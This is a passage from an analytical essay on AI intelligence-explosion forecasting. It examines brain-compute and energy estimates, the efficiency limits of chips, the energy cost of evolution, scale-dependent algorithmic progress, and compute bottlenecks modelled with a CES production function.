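A more useful estimate starts from how much ordinary computing would be enough to match the brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods, such as counting the brain's signalling events and scaling up from artificial neural networks that perform some of the brain's tasks. He concluded that, given the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may lean towards low figures, and that memory could be a tighter limit than arithmetic.

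In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) give a much higher estimate of the brain's own computation, 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. They think a machine might need ten thousand times more or less. The table converts the estimates to power at 2.9×10¹¹ useful FLOP per joule, the efficiency of the training run in the worked example.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | Power |
|---|---|---|
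| Carlsmith, low end of plausible range | 10¹³ | 34 W |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 3.4 kW |
| Carlsmith, high end of plausible range | 10¹⁷ | 340 kW |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | 340 MW to 3.4 GW |
| Blue Brain simulation, scaled up | 4×10²³ | 1.4 TW |

At the low estimate of 3.4 kilowatts, electricity would cost 34 cents an hour at ten US cents per kilowatt-hour, which would hardly affect whether a company used an AI researcher or a human one. At the high estimate of 340 megawatts, one artificial mind would fill a large data centre and use $34,000 of electricity an hour. A software explosion could then begin only after software or chips had improved by several orders of magnitude.

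Carlsmith's figure deserves more weight, though he says himself that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. It also fits roughly with Byrnes's guess that a brain-like method would run on one gaming GPU. With 3.4 kilowatts per brain, f in the Erasi equation drops from 2.7×10¹³ to about 290:

| Machine must beat, threefold | Published f | f of 290 |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 9.7×10¹⁴ W | 10 kW |
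| A million people | 9.7×10²⁰ W | 10 GW |
| Eight billion people | 7.8×10²⁴ W | 83 TW |

Outdoing all of humanity at once would still take more than thirty times the electricity the world produced in 2015. But as Yudkowsky pointed out, very little of humanity's brainpower goes into research. Outdoing a million people would take about five times OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025, which is a great deal of power but physically possible.

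### Educating a person and training a model

People also seem to need far less energy to train. A brain running on 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours by the age of 20. The estimates for training Grok 4, 0.31 and 0.49 terawatt-hours, are 90,000 and 140,000 times as much. Counting the whole body, at Winfield's figure of roughly 9,000 kilojoules a day, would raise the human total to about 18 megawatt-hours, and even the lower Grok 4 estimate would be about 17,000 times that.

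A company can train a model once and run many copies of it, while every person has to learn from the beginning. Half a terawatt-hour of training energy spread over a million copies is 500 kilowatt-hours each, a seventh of what a person's brain uses while growing up. The copies all know the same things, so they aren't equivalent to a million people with different educations, but a company that wants a million AI researchers still needs only one training run.

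With that many copies, running them soon takes more energy than training did. A copy drawing 3.4 kilowatts uses 3.5 megawatt-hours in six weeks. If AI systems have an energy disadvantage in the long run, it will come mainly from the power each copy draws, which better chips could reduce.

### How much better conventional chips can get

Almost all processors use a technology called CMOS, in which transistors switch by charging and discharging. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient it could become by adding the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging the wires between them:

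energy per operation = Q × n + C × L × w × V²

Q is the energy needed to switch one transistor and n is the number of switches per operation. C is the capacitance of a metre of wire, L is the average wire length, w is the number of wires charged and V is the voltage. Ho and colleagues set Q at 3×10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, roughly 10 to 350 times the Landauer minimum, because a transistor has to hold its state reliably. They put n and w at 30 to 3,000 for operations on only four-bit numbers, and V at 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today.

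They then drew values at random from these ranges many times. Their central estimate is that chips could become about 200 times as efficient as the H100 before reaching the limit. One standard deviation either way is a factor of five, so the gain could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. Chip efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 200-fold gain would take 21 years.

A 200-fold gain would cut the power needed for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s from 3.4 kilowatts to 17 watts, slightly less than the brain uses. So if Carlsmith's estimate is right, even conventional chips could eventually match the brain's energy efficiency. If a mind needs 10²⁰ FLOP/s, it would still require 1.7 megawatts after the same gain.

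A little over two orders of magnitude is not much for an intelligence explosion, compared with the 6 to 16 orders in Forethought's range for possible software gains. Once chips approached their limit, more physical computation would need proportionally more electricity, and only better software could reduce the energy needed for a given ability. But the limit applies only to conventional designs. Ho and colleagues exclude reversible and analogue computing, optical connections and chips that compute inside their memory. AI systems good at research might develop one of these.

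### Cannell's claim about the brain

If the brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts, each takes 2×10⁻¹⁴ joules, nearly seven million times the Landauer minimum. Yudkowsky has similarly claimed that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit, which would leave a lot of room for hardware to overtake it. Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is already close to the practical limits, and concludes that an explosion would be slower. If matching the brain uses up most of the possible hardware gains, AI systems can't then improve chips another millionfold.

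Cannell objects to comparing an operation in the brain with erasing one bit. A synapse, the connection between two neurons, multiplies and adds analogue signals, which takes orders of magnitude more energy than flipping a switch. He also says moving signals along wires uses most of the energy in any efficient computer. The brain reduces this energy use by storing the strength of each connection in the synapse that uses it, whereas a conventional chip fetches each connection's strength from memory.

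The figures from Ho and colleagues partly support him. At their central estimate of the limit for conventional chips, a chip working with 16-bit numbers would do about six times as many operations per joule as a brain that does 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the brain does 10¹⁷, it is already well past that limit. So the brain may be close to the best that conventional chips can do, which is a weaker claim than being close to the best physics allows.

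*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes the stronger claim and calls Cannell's thermodynamic analysis flawed. A comment under *Brain Efficiency* questions his model of wires, noting that a 10-gigabit Ethernet link sends data through 100 metres of copper using 2 to 5 watts at each end. With data flowing both ways, that is 2 to 5 picojoules per bit per metre, compared with about 32 for random data by the earlier estimate for a wire on a chip. The energy needed to move a bit therefore depends a good deal on how engineers send it, and the minimum can't be inferred from existing chips.

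The outcome matters less for energy than it might seem. Cannell estimated that people who knew the brain's remaining secrets could run about 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network, one per GPU, on a megawatt. Each copy would use 1 kilowatt, making it about 100 times less efficient than a brain, and its electricity would cost roughly $900 a year. He considers this unimportant because human workers cost tens of thousands of times more than the energy they run on. Another commenter compares brains to birds, which fly further per calorie than aircraft, though that hasn't held aircraft back.

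Most arguments for an intelligence explosion concern software efficiency, which Cannell's post doesn't directly address. A brain could use almost the minimum possible energy for each operation and still perform a million times more operations than a task requires. His claim, if true, mainly rules out an explosion driven by more efficient chips.

Energy could still limit how many artificial minds can run at once. According to a calculation in a comment under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, the world's power output would support 250 million of them at 20 kilowatts each. That would limit an AI economy but would hardly limit AI research.

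### Whether a designer must repeat evolution's search

Winfield worries instead that an intelligence might run on very little power but could still take an enormous amount of energy to find, as it did in nature. In *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, he follows the human line through seven stages, from single cells to hominids. For each stage, he multiplies the energy one individual used before reproducing by the population size and the number of generations. He reports a total of about 8,000 exajoules (one exajoule is 278 terawatt-hours), but his inputs actually give about 800, because every stage in his table is ten times too high.

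This is a lower bound, since it leaves out the plants, insects and other species that human ancestors depended on. For an upper bound, Winfield uses all the energy that photosynthesis has ever captured, 5.7×10¹² exajoules. He doubts that anyone can determine where the true figure lies between these bounds.

For evolution inside a computer, he uses the formula

E = g × p × e

where g is the number of generations, p is the population and e is the energy needed to simulate and test one individual. A typical experiment evolves the controller of a simple robot, with about 100 artificial neurons, over 1,000 generations of 100 individuals. An ordinary workstation can do this in ten hours on 2.5 kilowatt-hours. For a brain of human complexity, Winfield's later essay puts e at 0.1 exajoules. Testing a million individuals, which he calls very optimistic, would then take 100,000 exajoules, about as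 much energy as humanity would use in 200 years at the 2010 rate.

His value for e, 28 terawatt-hours for one test, is probably much too high. It is more than fifty times the energy of Grok 4's training run. Running a brain-sized network at 3.4 kilowatts for 20 years would take about 600 megawatt-hours, and a million such tests would take 600 terawatt-hours, or 3% of the world's electricity production in 2015. But a million individuals is very few. Winfield's own table implies 400 million hominids over the last six million years. Testing that many at 600 megawatt-hours each would bring the total back to nearly 900 exajoules, so blind evolution of a human-level mind could well need more energy than we could supply.

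But a designer doesn't have to search blindly. Winfield accepts this, and names design and reverse-engineering as alternatives to artificial evolution. He was answering the philosopher David Chalmers, who had suggested that artificial evolution might produce human-level AI and then surpass it.

Natural selection responds only to how well a whole organism survives and reproduces, whereas gradient descent, the usual method for training today's networks, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the network's error. For a network with 100 billion parameters, this takes about three times the computation of running the network once. Getting the same information by altering one parameter at a time would take 100 billion additional runs.

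Designers can also use much of what evolution produced, by studying the brain and training their systems on human writing, without repeating the billions of years it took. The research programme around Grok 4 used perhaps two to five terawatt-hours, by the rough estimate given earlier. Winfield's 100,000 exajoules is 28 million terawatt-hours, at least five million times as much.

That comparison is less reassuring for abilities beyond the human level, because there is no superhuman writing to train on. A system would have to learn from experiments, proofs or practice, and simulating a rich enough world to practise in can take a lot of computation. Winfield cites work by Auerbach and Bongard (2014), who spent 100 processor-years evolving virtual creatures that could only crawl across ridged ice. He also expects each gain in intelligence to be harder to find than the last. A designer can avoid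 most of evolution's search but still needs energy for whatever experiments remain, and Landauer's principle and the history of life don't show how many that will be.

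## Whether algorithmic gains depend on scale

Physical limits allow large savings from better software, but a software explosion needs those savings on existing chips. The definition of effective compute assumes that a method's saving does not grow with the size of the training run. If it does grow, some of the progress that researchers have credited to software came from building larger data centres, and that progress would stop when the building stopped.

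### Measuring software progress

One way to measure software progress is to compare models that reached the same level of ability and see how fast the training compute they needed fell. Epoch AI calls this "lines on a graph". Few models with known compute reach the same level, so a single pair can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from this pair would imply a 240-million-fold reduction in a year.

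The estimated rate of progress also depends on the accuracy level chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated how quickly better algorithms reduced the compute needed for image recognition. At 60% accuracy, the compute needed halved every 7.7 months, about a threefold reduction per year. At 88%, close to the best systems of the time, it halved every 0.67 months, about a 250,000-fold reduction per year.

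The other way is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and added the date to the Chinchilla formula:

L = A/(N × q_N)^α + B/(D × q_D)^β

Here q_N and q_D measure how well the software at a given time uses parameters and data, and both grow exponentially with time. The fit implies that the compute needed for a given loss halves about every eight months (95% interval: 5 to 14 months), which means it falls roughly threefold a year (1.8 to 5.3). Epoch AI later recalculated the interval for the yearly figure with updated data, and it widened to between 1.5 and 64.

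*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies a similar method to a capability score that combines many tests. Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used lines on a graph, while Parker Whitfill, Snodin and Becker fitted another statistical model. Epoch AI's 2026 review collects their results:

| Estimate | Fall in compute needed, per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
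| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3-fold | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct observation | 10-fold | 2 to 400 (range) |
| Scher | 16-fold (median), 20-fold (overall guess) | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The estimates differ partly because the studies measure different things. Ho and colleagues cover only pre-training and judge models by how well they predict standard collections of text. The later studies use benchmarks, so they also capture some gains from post-training and from training data that developers chose with those benchmarks in mind. All of the studies have limited data, because companies often don't disclose training compute and few benchmarks stay useful for more than a few years.

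Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a more serious objection. The formula that Ho and colleagues used assumes that all laboratories had equally good software on a given date, which is clearly false. Suppose one laboratory has such good methods that it can lead with a modest amount of data, while a weaker rival needs an enormous amount to keep up. Comparing the two makes extra data seem to achieve very little, so a statistical fit attributes too little of the improvement over the years to data and too much to software. The error goes the other way if the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data.

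Whitfill thinks the first error may be the larger one. Controlled experiments, in which the software stays the same, give an exponent for data of about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues found about 0.04. This suggests Ho and colleagues overstated the growth rate of software by a factor of about nine. If that applied to their whole estimate, the threefold annual gain would shrink to 13%. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two kinds of study also differ in other ways. In his simulations, true progress of 45% a year could appear as 16.5% or 93%, depending on how laboratories chose their data.

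### Transformers and LSTMs

Whitfill recommends experiments to get around the problem. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained three families of small language models on the same web text: LSTMs, transformers similar to the original 2017 design, and modern transformers. The models had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips.

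For each family, Gundlach and colleagues fitted a formula to the loss above the floor, where C is the training compute in FLOP:

modern transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Ten times the compute cuts the transformer's loss above the floor by 19%, but the LSTM's by only 14%, so the gap between them widens as the models grow. An LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29 times as much to match one trained with about 3×10¹⁶ FLOP. The two formulas together imply that the transformer's advantage grows in proportion to C^0.39, where C is its training compute, so a tenfold increase in C multiplies the advantage by about 2.4.

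A developer who adopted the transformer and then trained a larger one every year would record a growing compute saving over the LSTM, even if nobody invented anything new. If the developer stayed at 3×10¹⁶ FLOP, the saving would remain 29-fold.

The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network processes each token. The series improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at twofold.

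They then extrapolated to 1.3×10²² FLOP, the compute they take as typical of notable models in 2023:

| Change | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold |
| Kaplan's balance of parameters and data to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold |
| Other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

A 3,360-fold gain is 11.7 doublings, and the first two changes provide 10.4 of them, or 88%. The second change, switching to the Chinchilla balance, corrected Kaplan and colleagues' advice to favour larger models, which wasted more compute as scale rose. By the formula Gundlach and colleagues derive, the switch reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, but about 7 at 10²³.

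Almost all of this progress disappears in very small models. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, the tested changes give a total gain of 7.9-fold. Adding generous published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens raises this to about 76-fold. By comparison, Ho and colleagues' trend implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

### Five orders of magnitude of extrapolation

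The largest LSTMs in the experiments used only about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figure for 2023 assumes that both lines stay straight over another five orders of magnitude of compute. Extrapolating that far magnifies small errors in the slopes. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction, holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

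The paper's estimates showed the same sensitivity when it was revised. The first version put the transformer's advantage at 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3×10¹⁶, close to the present figures, but extrapolated to a total gain of more than 20,000-fold at about 10²³ FLOP. On the revised slopes, going from 1.3×10²² to 2×10²³ FLOP accounts for roughly a threefold difference, and the rest comes from changes in the analysis. The share due to the two main innovations hardly changed from the 91% in the first version, reported in MIT FutureTech's *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, and they also provide most of the gain throughout the sensitivity test.

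The LSTM's slope is the weakest part of the evidence. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. They did tune the learning rate separately for each family, and their transformer slope agrees with an independent study, which is somewhat reassuring. The results show that one very important method saves more compute in larger runs, at least within the range tested, but the size of the effect in a frontier model is still a guess. Cunningham and colleagues go further, saying that the work proves "conclusively" that the usual model of software progress is wrong.

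The earlier data couldn't have settled whether algorithmic gains depend on scale. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of their statistical model, and the ones that let the slopes differ between designs or change over time fitted nearly as well as the one they chose.

### Methods that help at every size

Gundlach and colleagues also removed newer components from a small transformer one at a time. Most saved less than a factor of two in compute. Four changes together saved a factor of only 1.33, although their separate gains multiply to 3.55. The researchers compare removing a component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car runs badly partly because its other parts don't fit the old engine, so the test exaggerates how much the modern engine contributed. AI researchers who found hundreds of small improvements might likewise gain less in total than the separate results suggest.

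Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports a more encouraging result. A University of Chicago team found that three methods it classed as useful at any scale reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5 on a model with 165 million parameters. The methods were layer normalisation, which keeps signals inside the network at a steady size; rotary embeddings, which encode the order of words; and FlashAttention, which makes better use of a chip's memory.

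*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), the team's revised paper, gives results for two sizes of model. It also tests multi-query attention and sparse attention, which make the part of a transformer that relates words to one another more efficient. The team expected these methods to help only in large models.

| Method | Gain with about 50 million parameters | Gain with about 110 million parameters |
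|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

A figure below 1 means the method wasted compute. The two compute-saving methods improved with model size, as the team predicted. But the gain from the three supposedly scale-independent methods halved when the model doubled in size, which suggests they may matter less in large models.

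These results are weak evidence. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the team stopped every run after 50,000 steps, although the full-sized model needs about 600,000. The published gains also conflict with the published losses. In the larger model, both multi-query and sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline, so both gains should be at least 1 by the team's definition.

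FlashAttention shows a limitation of measuring progress in FLOP. It left the number of operations almost unchanged but cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320. The chips spent less time waiting for data, so the method saved energy, and most estimates of software progress leave out this saving.

The best-known methods are hard to sort into those whose gains depend on scale and those whose gains don't. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture of experts as a fixed twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. Forethought also cites evidence that filtering out poor training data helps less as compute rises, until it is best not to filter at all. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems probably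 needs a fairly large model, since a model that never solves a problem has no successes to learn from. Nobody has measured how the gains from reinforcement learning change with scale the way Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer.

### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800 chips while American export controls limited its access to better chips. The final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or slightly worse, took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s. At the worked case's 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that is about 4 gigawatt-hours for DeepSeek-V3 and 43 for Llama 3.1.

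Josephson takes this as evidence that models can keep improving on limited hardware, but he also points out that the methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale. These methods included mixture of experts and a way of storing less information about earlier words in a text. DeepSeek also did some of the arithmetic at lower precision. In his account, a company whose chip supply stopped growing could still make progress if it already had enough chips.

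An elevenfold saving in chip-hours isn't a clean measure of better algorithms, because the two companies used different chips and training data, and the figures cover only the final runs. Some people also doubt DeepSeek's numbers. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and put more trust in an earlier experiment, in which a mixture-of-experts model trained about seven times as fast as an ordinary model using the same compute per token.

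### Better data

If software improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. Epoch AI finds this hard to believe, because the two models' designs aren't very different. Its review attributes much of the improvement to better data, following an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge. Developers used to train on largely uncurated web pages. They now process those pages heavily, write synthetic examples with other models, and pay specialist companies for material. One of these companies, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025.

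Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining a publicly documented training method from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public data collection from each of those years. They trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer methods by a factor of 3.7. Multiplying these separate gains would give 44, but the oldest method with the oldest data needed only about 15 times as much compute as the newest method with the newest data. That is a gain of 1.57 times a year over six years.

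In these experiments, replacing both brought little more than replacing the data alone. Patel and Han nonetheless describe the two gains as mostly independent, because a model that adds a separate effect for each explains 88% of the variation in test scores. Either the gains overlap more than this suggests, or the compute factors are noisy. Patel and Han warn that small models are unusually sensitive to poor data, and that most of the data collections are selected from the same archive of web pages, which limits how much developers can improve them. They also think better methods mattered mainly by making very large training runs possible, for instance by stopping them from breaking down partway through. An experiment limited to 10¹⁹ FLOP can't detect that benefit.

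A cheap reproduction of GPT-2 also suggests that data matters. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, discusses nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it takes three hours on eight H100s and costs $73, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, nanochat's training uses 34 kilowatt-hours, a little more than an average American home uses in a day. Byrnes explains the 600-fold fall in cost roughly as follows:

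| Cause | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software better fitted to the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

The division is a guess by someone who says he has never trained a language model. He estimates more broadly that learning algorithms, apart from the transformer, have improved less than tenfold since 2018. He also points out that gains from fitting software to hardware are limited, since a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time.

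Scale and data aren't mutually exclusive explanations, because better data could itself change the slope of the line. Data also explains the 700-fold fall that Cunningham and colleagues report in the compute needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text. Growth in the largest runs can't account for that fall, because the comparison is between systems at one fixed level of ability. The switch from LSTMs to transformers can't either, because GPT-2 was already a transformer.

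### The teacher's energy

Synthetic data makes energy use harder to account for when a larger model writes it. In distillation, the method used to train DistilBERT, a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher", and published figures usually count only the student's training compute. A student that needed 3% of its teacher's compute, like DistilBERT, would appear to be 33 times as efficient. If training the teacher used 0.49 terawatt-hours, as in the worked example, training the student would use about 0.015 terawatt-hours, but training both would use 3% more energy than training the teacher alone.

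Distillation does save energy for a developer who already has the teacher or can use a competitor's. Ten such students would need only 0.15 terawatt-hours in total. But Epoch AI points out that ordinary distillation doesn't raise the maximum ability achievable with a given amount of compute, because the student only reproduces what a model trained with more compute can already do. A large model that looks like poor value may also have served as a teacher. For example, Epoch AI sees some chance that OpenAI partly distilled its o3 reasoning model from GPT-4.5.

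A model could also teach a successor without being larger than it, by reasoning at length and passing on only the best answers. Byrnes counts this as distillation from more thinking time to less. It uses energy to run an existing model rather than to train a larger teacher. At Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 watt-hours for a reply of about 500 tokens, writing a trillion tokens of answers would take about 1.2 gigawatt-hours. If the model wrote 40 tokens of reasoning for each token it kept, the total would be about 49 gigawatt-hours, a tenth of the worked training run. This looks like the most promising way to keep improving data on a fixed stock of chips, though its energy use would rise quickly if harder problems needed much longer reasoning or many failed attempts.

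### Progress without larger training runs

Several of these results give a rate of software progress that doesn't depend on growing compute. The table leaves out the switch from LSTMs and, for nanochat, the savings from cheaper hardware and more efficient use of it.

| Evidence | Period | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, after the first transformer, at 1.3×10²² FLOP | 2017–2023 | 9.6-fold | 1.5-fold |
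| Patel and Han, methods and data together | 2019–2025 | 15-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Byrnes on nanochat, algorithms and data | 2019–2026 | 40-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Cunningham and colleagues, matching GPT-2 at predicting text | 2019–2026 | 700-fold | 2.5-fold |

All four rates are well below Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold. A thousandfold gain takes 17 years at 1.5-fold a year and about seven and a half at 2.5-fold. Automated researchers might work much faster than people, but they would start from this slower rate. Estimates of r are also too high if they count the effects of larger training runs as gains from research. However, the table mostly leaves out post-training, the source of many recent gains, so it probably understates what a company could now achieve on fixed compute.

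Algorithmic gains that depend on scale can require much more energy. With the slopes that Gundlach and colleagues measured, and no new ideas, raising the transformer's effective compute a thousandfold relative to the LSTM takes about 145 times the physical compute, and therefore about 145 times the energy on unchanged chips. The usual accounting would credit software with the remaining factor of seven.

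Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T, so if T stops growing, research can't raise capability above T². GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 with less training compute, so the real dependence on scale is weaker than this, but it would still slow an explosion on fixed chips.

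Forethought points out that scale-dependence could also make an explosion more likely. Based on the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, it estimates that efficiency would have doubled every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with about every 7 months as runs actually grew. But a software explosion would start with runs of perhaps 10²⁷ FLOP or more, where methods that are useless in small models might save a lot of compute. Gains at one scale are a poor guide to gains at another, which weakens any forecast based on small experiments. So far, though, this is only an argument that large savings might exist. A new scale-dependent method would also have to save a lot at the size of run the company can already afford, because gains that appear only in larger runs would require more chips and probably more power.

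## Whether new methods can be found without large experiments

Researchers usually find out whether a new method works by training a model with it. If the test model has to be large, most of the researchers at a company with hundreds of thousands of AI researchers would soon be waiting for chips. More researchers, or smarter ones, would then speed up progress only a little, and going faster would take more chips and electricity. If small experiments are enough, the same researchers could make rapid progress with the chips they already have.

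The number of experiments a company can run depends on their size. A training run like the worked case uses 0.49 terawatt-hours, so chips drawing 1 gigawatt all year could complete about 18 of them. The same chips could instead run 18,000 experiments a thousandth of that size, or 18 million a millionth of that size. With 300,000 AI researchers, the first option would allow one experiment a year for every 17 researchers, and the second would allow 60 a year for each researcher. These figures leave out the compute that runs the researchers themselves.

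### A ceiling on the speed of research

Economists often use a constant-elasticity production function to describe how two inputs combine. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, applies it to AI research:

Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labour, human or artificial. Each is scaled so that today's level equals 1. The weight a measures how much compute matters relative to labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other.

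Suppose K stays at 1 while L grows without limit. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the labour term disappears. With equal weights (a = 0.5), the maximum pace is then

0.5^(1/ρ)

The result depends heavily on σ:

- At σ = 0.83, ρ is −0.17/0.83, or about −0.2. The maximum is 0.5^(−5), so research can go at most 32 times as fast as today.
- At σ = 0.61, ρ is −0.39/0.61, or about −0.64. The maximum is 0.5^(−1.56), or about 3 times.
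- At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the maximum is 2 times.

There is no ceiling if σ is 1 or more. At exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = √(K × L), so a hundred times the labour makes research ten times as fast. Above 1, ρ is positive, so the labour term grows without limit as labour increases. Taken literally, the formula then implies that enough researchers could make progress with no experiments at all.

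The table shows how much faster research goes with equal weights and a fixed amount of experiment compute.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.61 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |

Even with a ceiling on its pace, progress could be very fast for a year. But once research reaches the ceiling, progress slows as ideas become harder to find. Forethought's forecast of three years of AI progress in one year required software to improve at least six times faster than today. With equal weights, no number of researchers could achieve that if σ were below 0.72.

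The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. Ho and Whitfill used two thirds in their estimate of research effort at OpenAI. At σ = 0.83, that weight would lower the ceiling from 32 to under 8, while a weight of one third would raise it to 243.

### What four laboratories' spending implies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and research compute for the progress it wanted. In that case,

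ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/c) + constant

where K/L is research compute per employee, w is the wage and c is the price of a unit of compute. If compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages, a company with σ = 2 will use four times as much compute per employee. With σ = 0.5, it will use only 1.4 times as much, because extra compute is of little use without people to direct it.

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies used so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. This implies an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which means researchers can easily replace compute.

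Whitfill and Wu then tried a different assumption, that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. They replaced research compute in the production function with the number of such experiments a company can afford:

E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

Here x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If they can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the number of experiments grew too.

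The same spending gives opposite answers because compute became cheaper, while frontier models grew so quickly that near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages. If researchers could have replaced these experiments, companies should have shifted their spending towards staff, but they shifted it towards compute.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates in several ways:

| Version | σ, using compute | σ, using near-frontier experiments |
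|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for other influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu consider the results similar throughout, but the estimate of σ = 0.89 is below 1. With equal weights, it would cap progress at about 325 times today's pace, which would hardly restrict the early part of an intelligence explosion. If σ were 0.13, even unlimited researchers would speed up progress by only about a tenth.

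Whether a software explosion is possible therefore depends on which of the two assumptions is right. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is above 1, an explosion only requires r to be above 1, as many published estimates are. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, new ideas must become so much easier to find as software improves that even a fixed number of human researchers would produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

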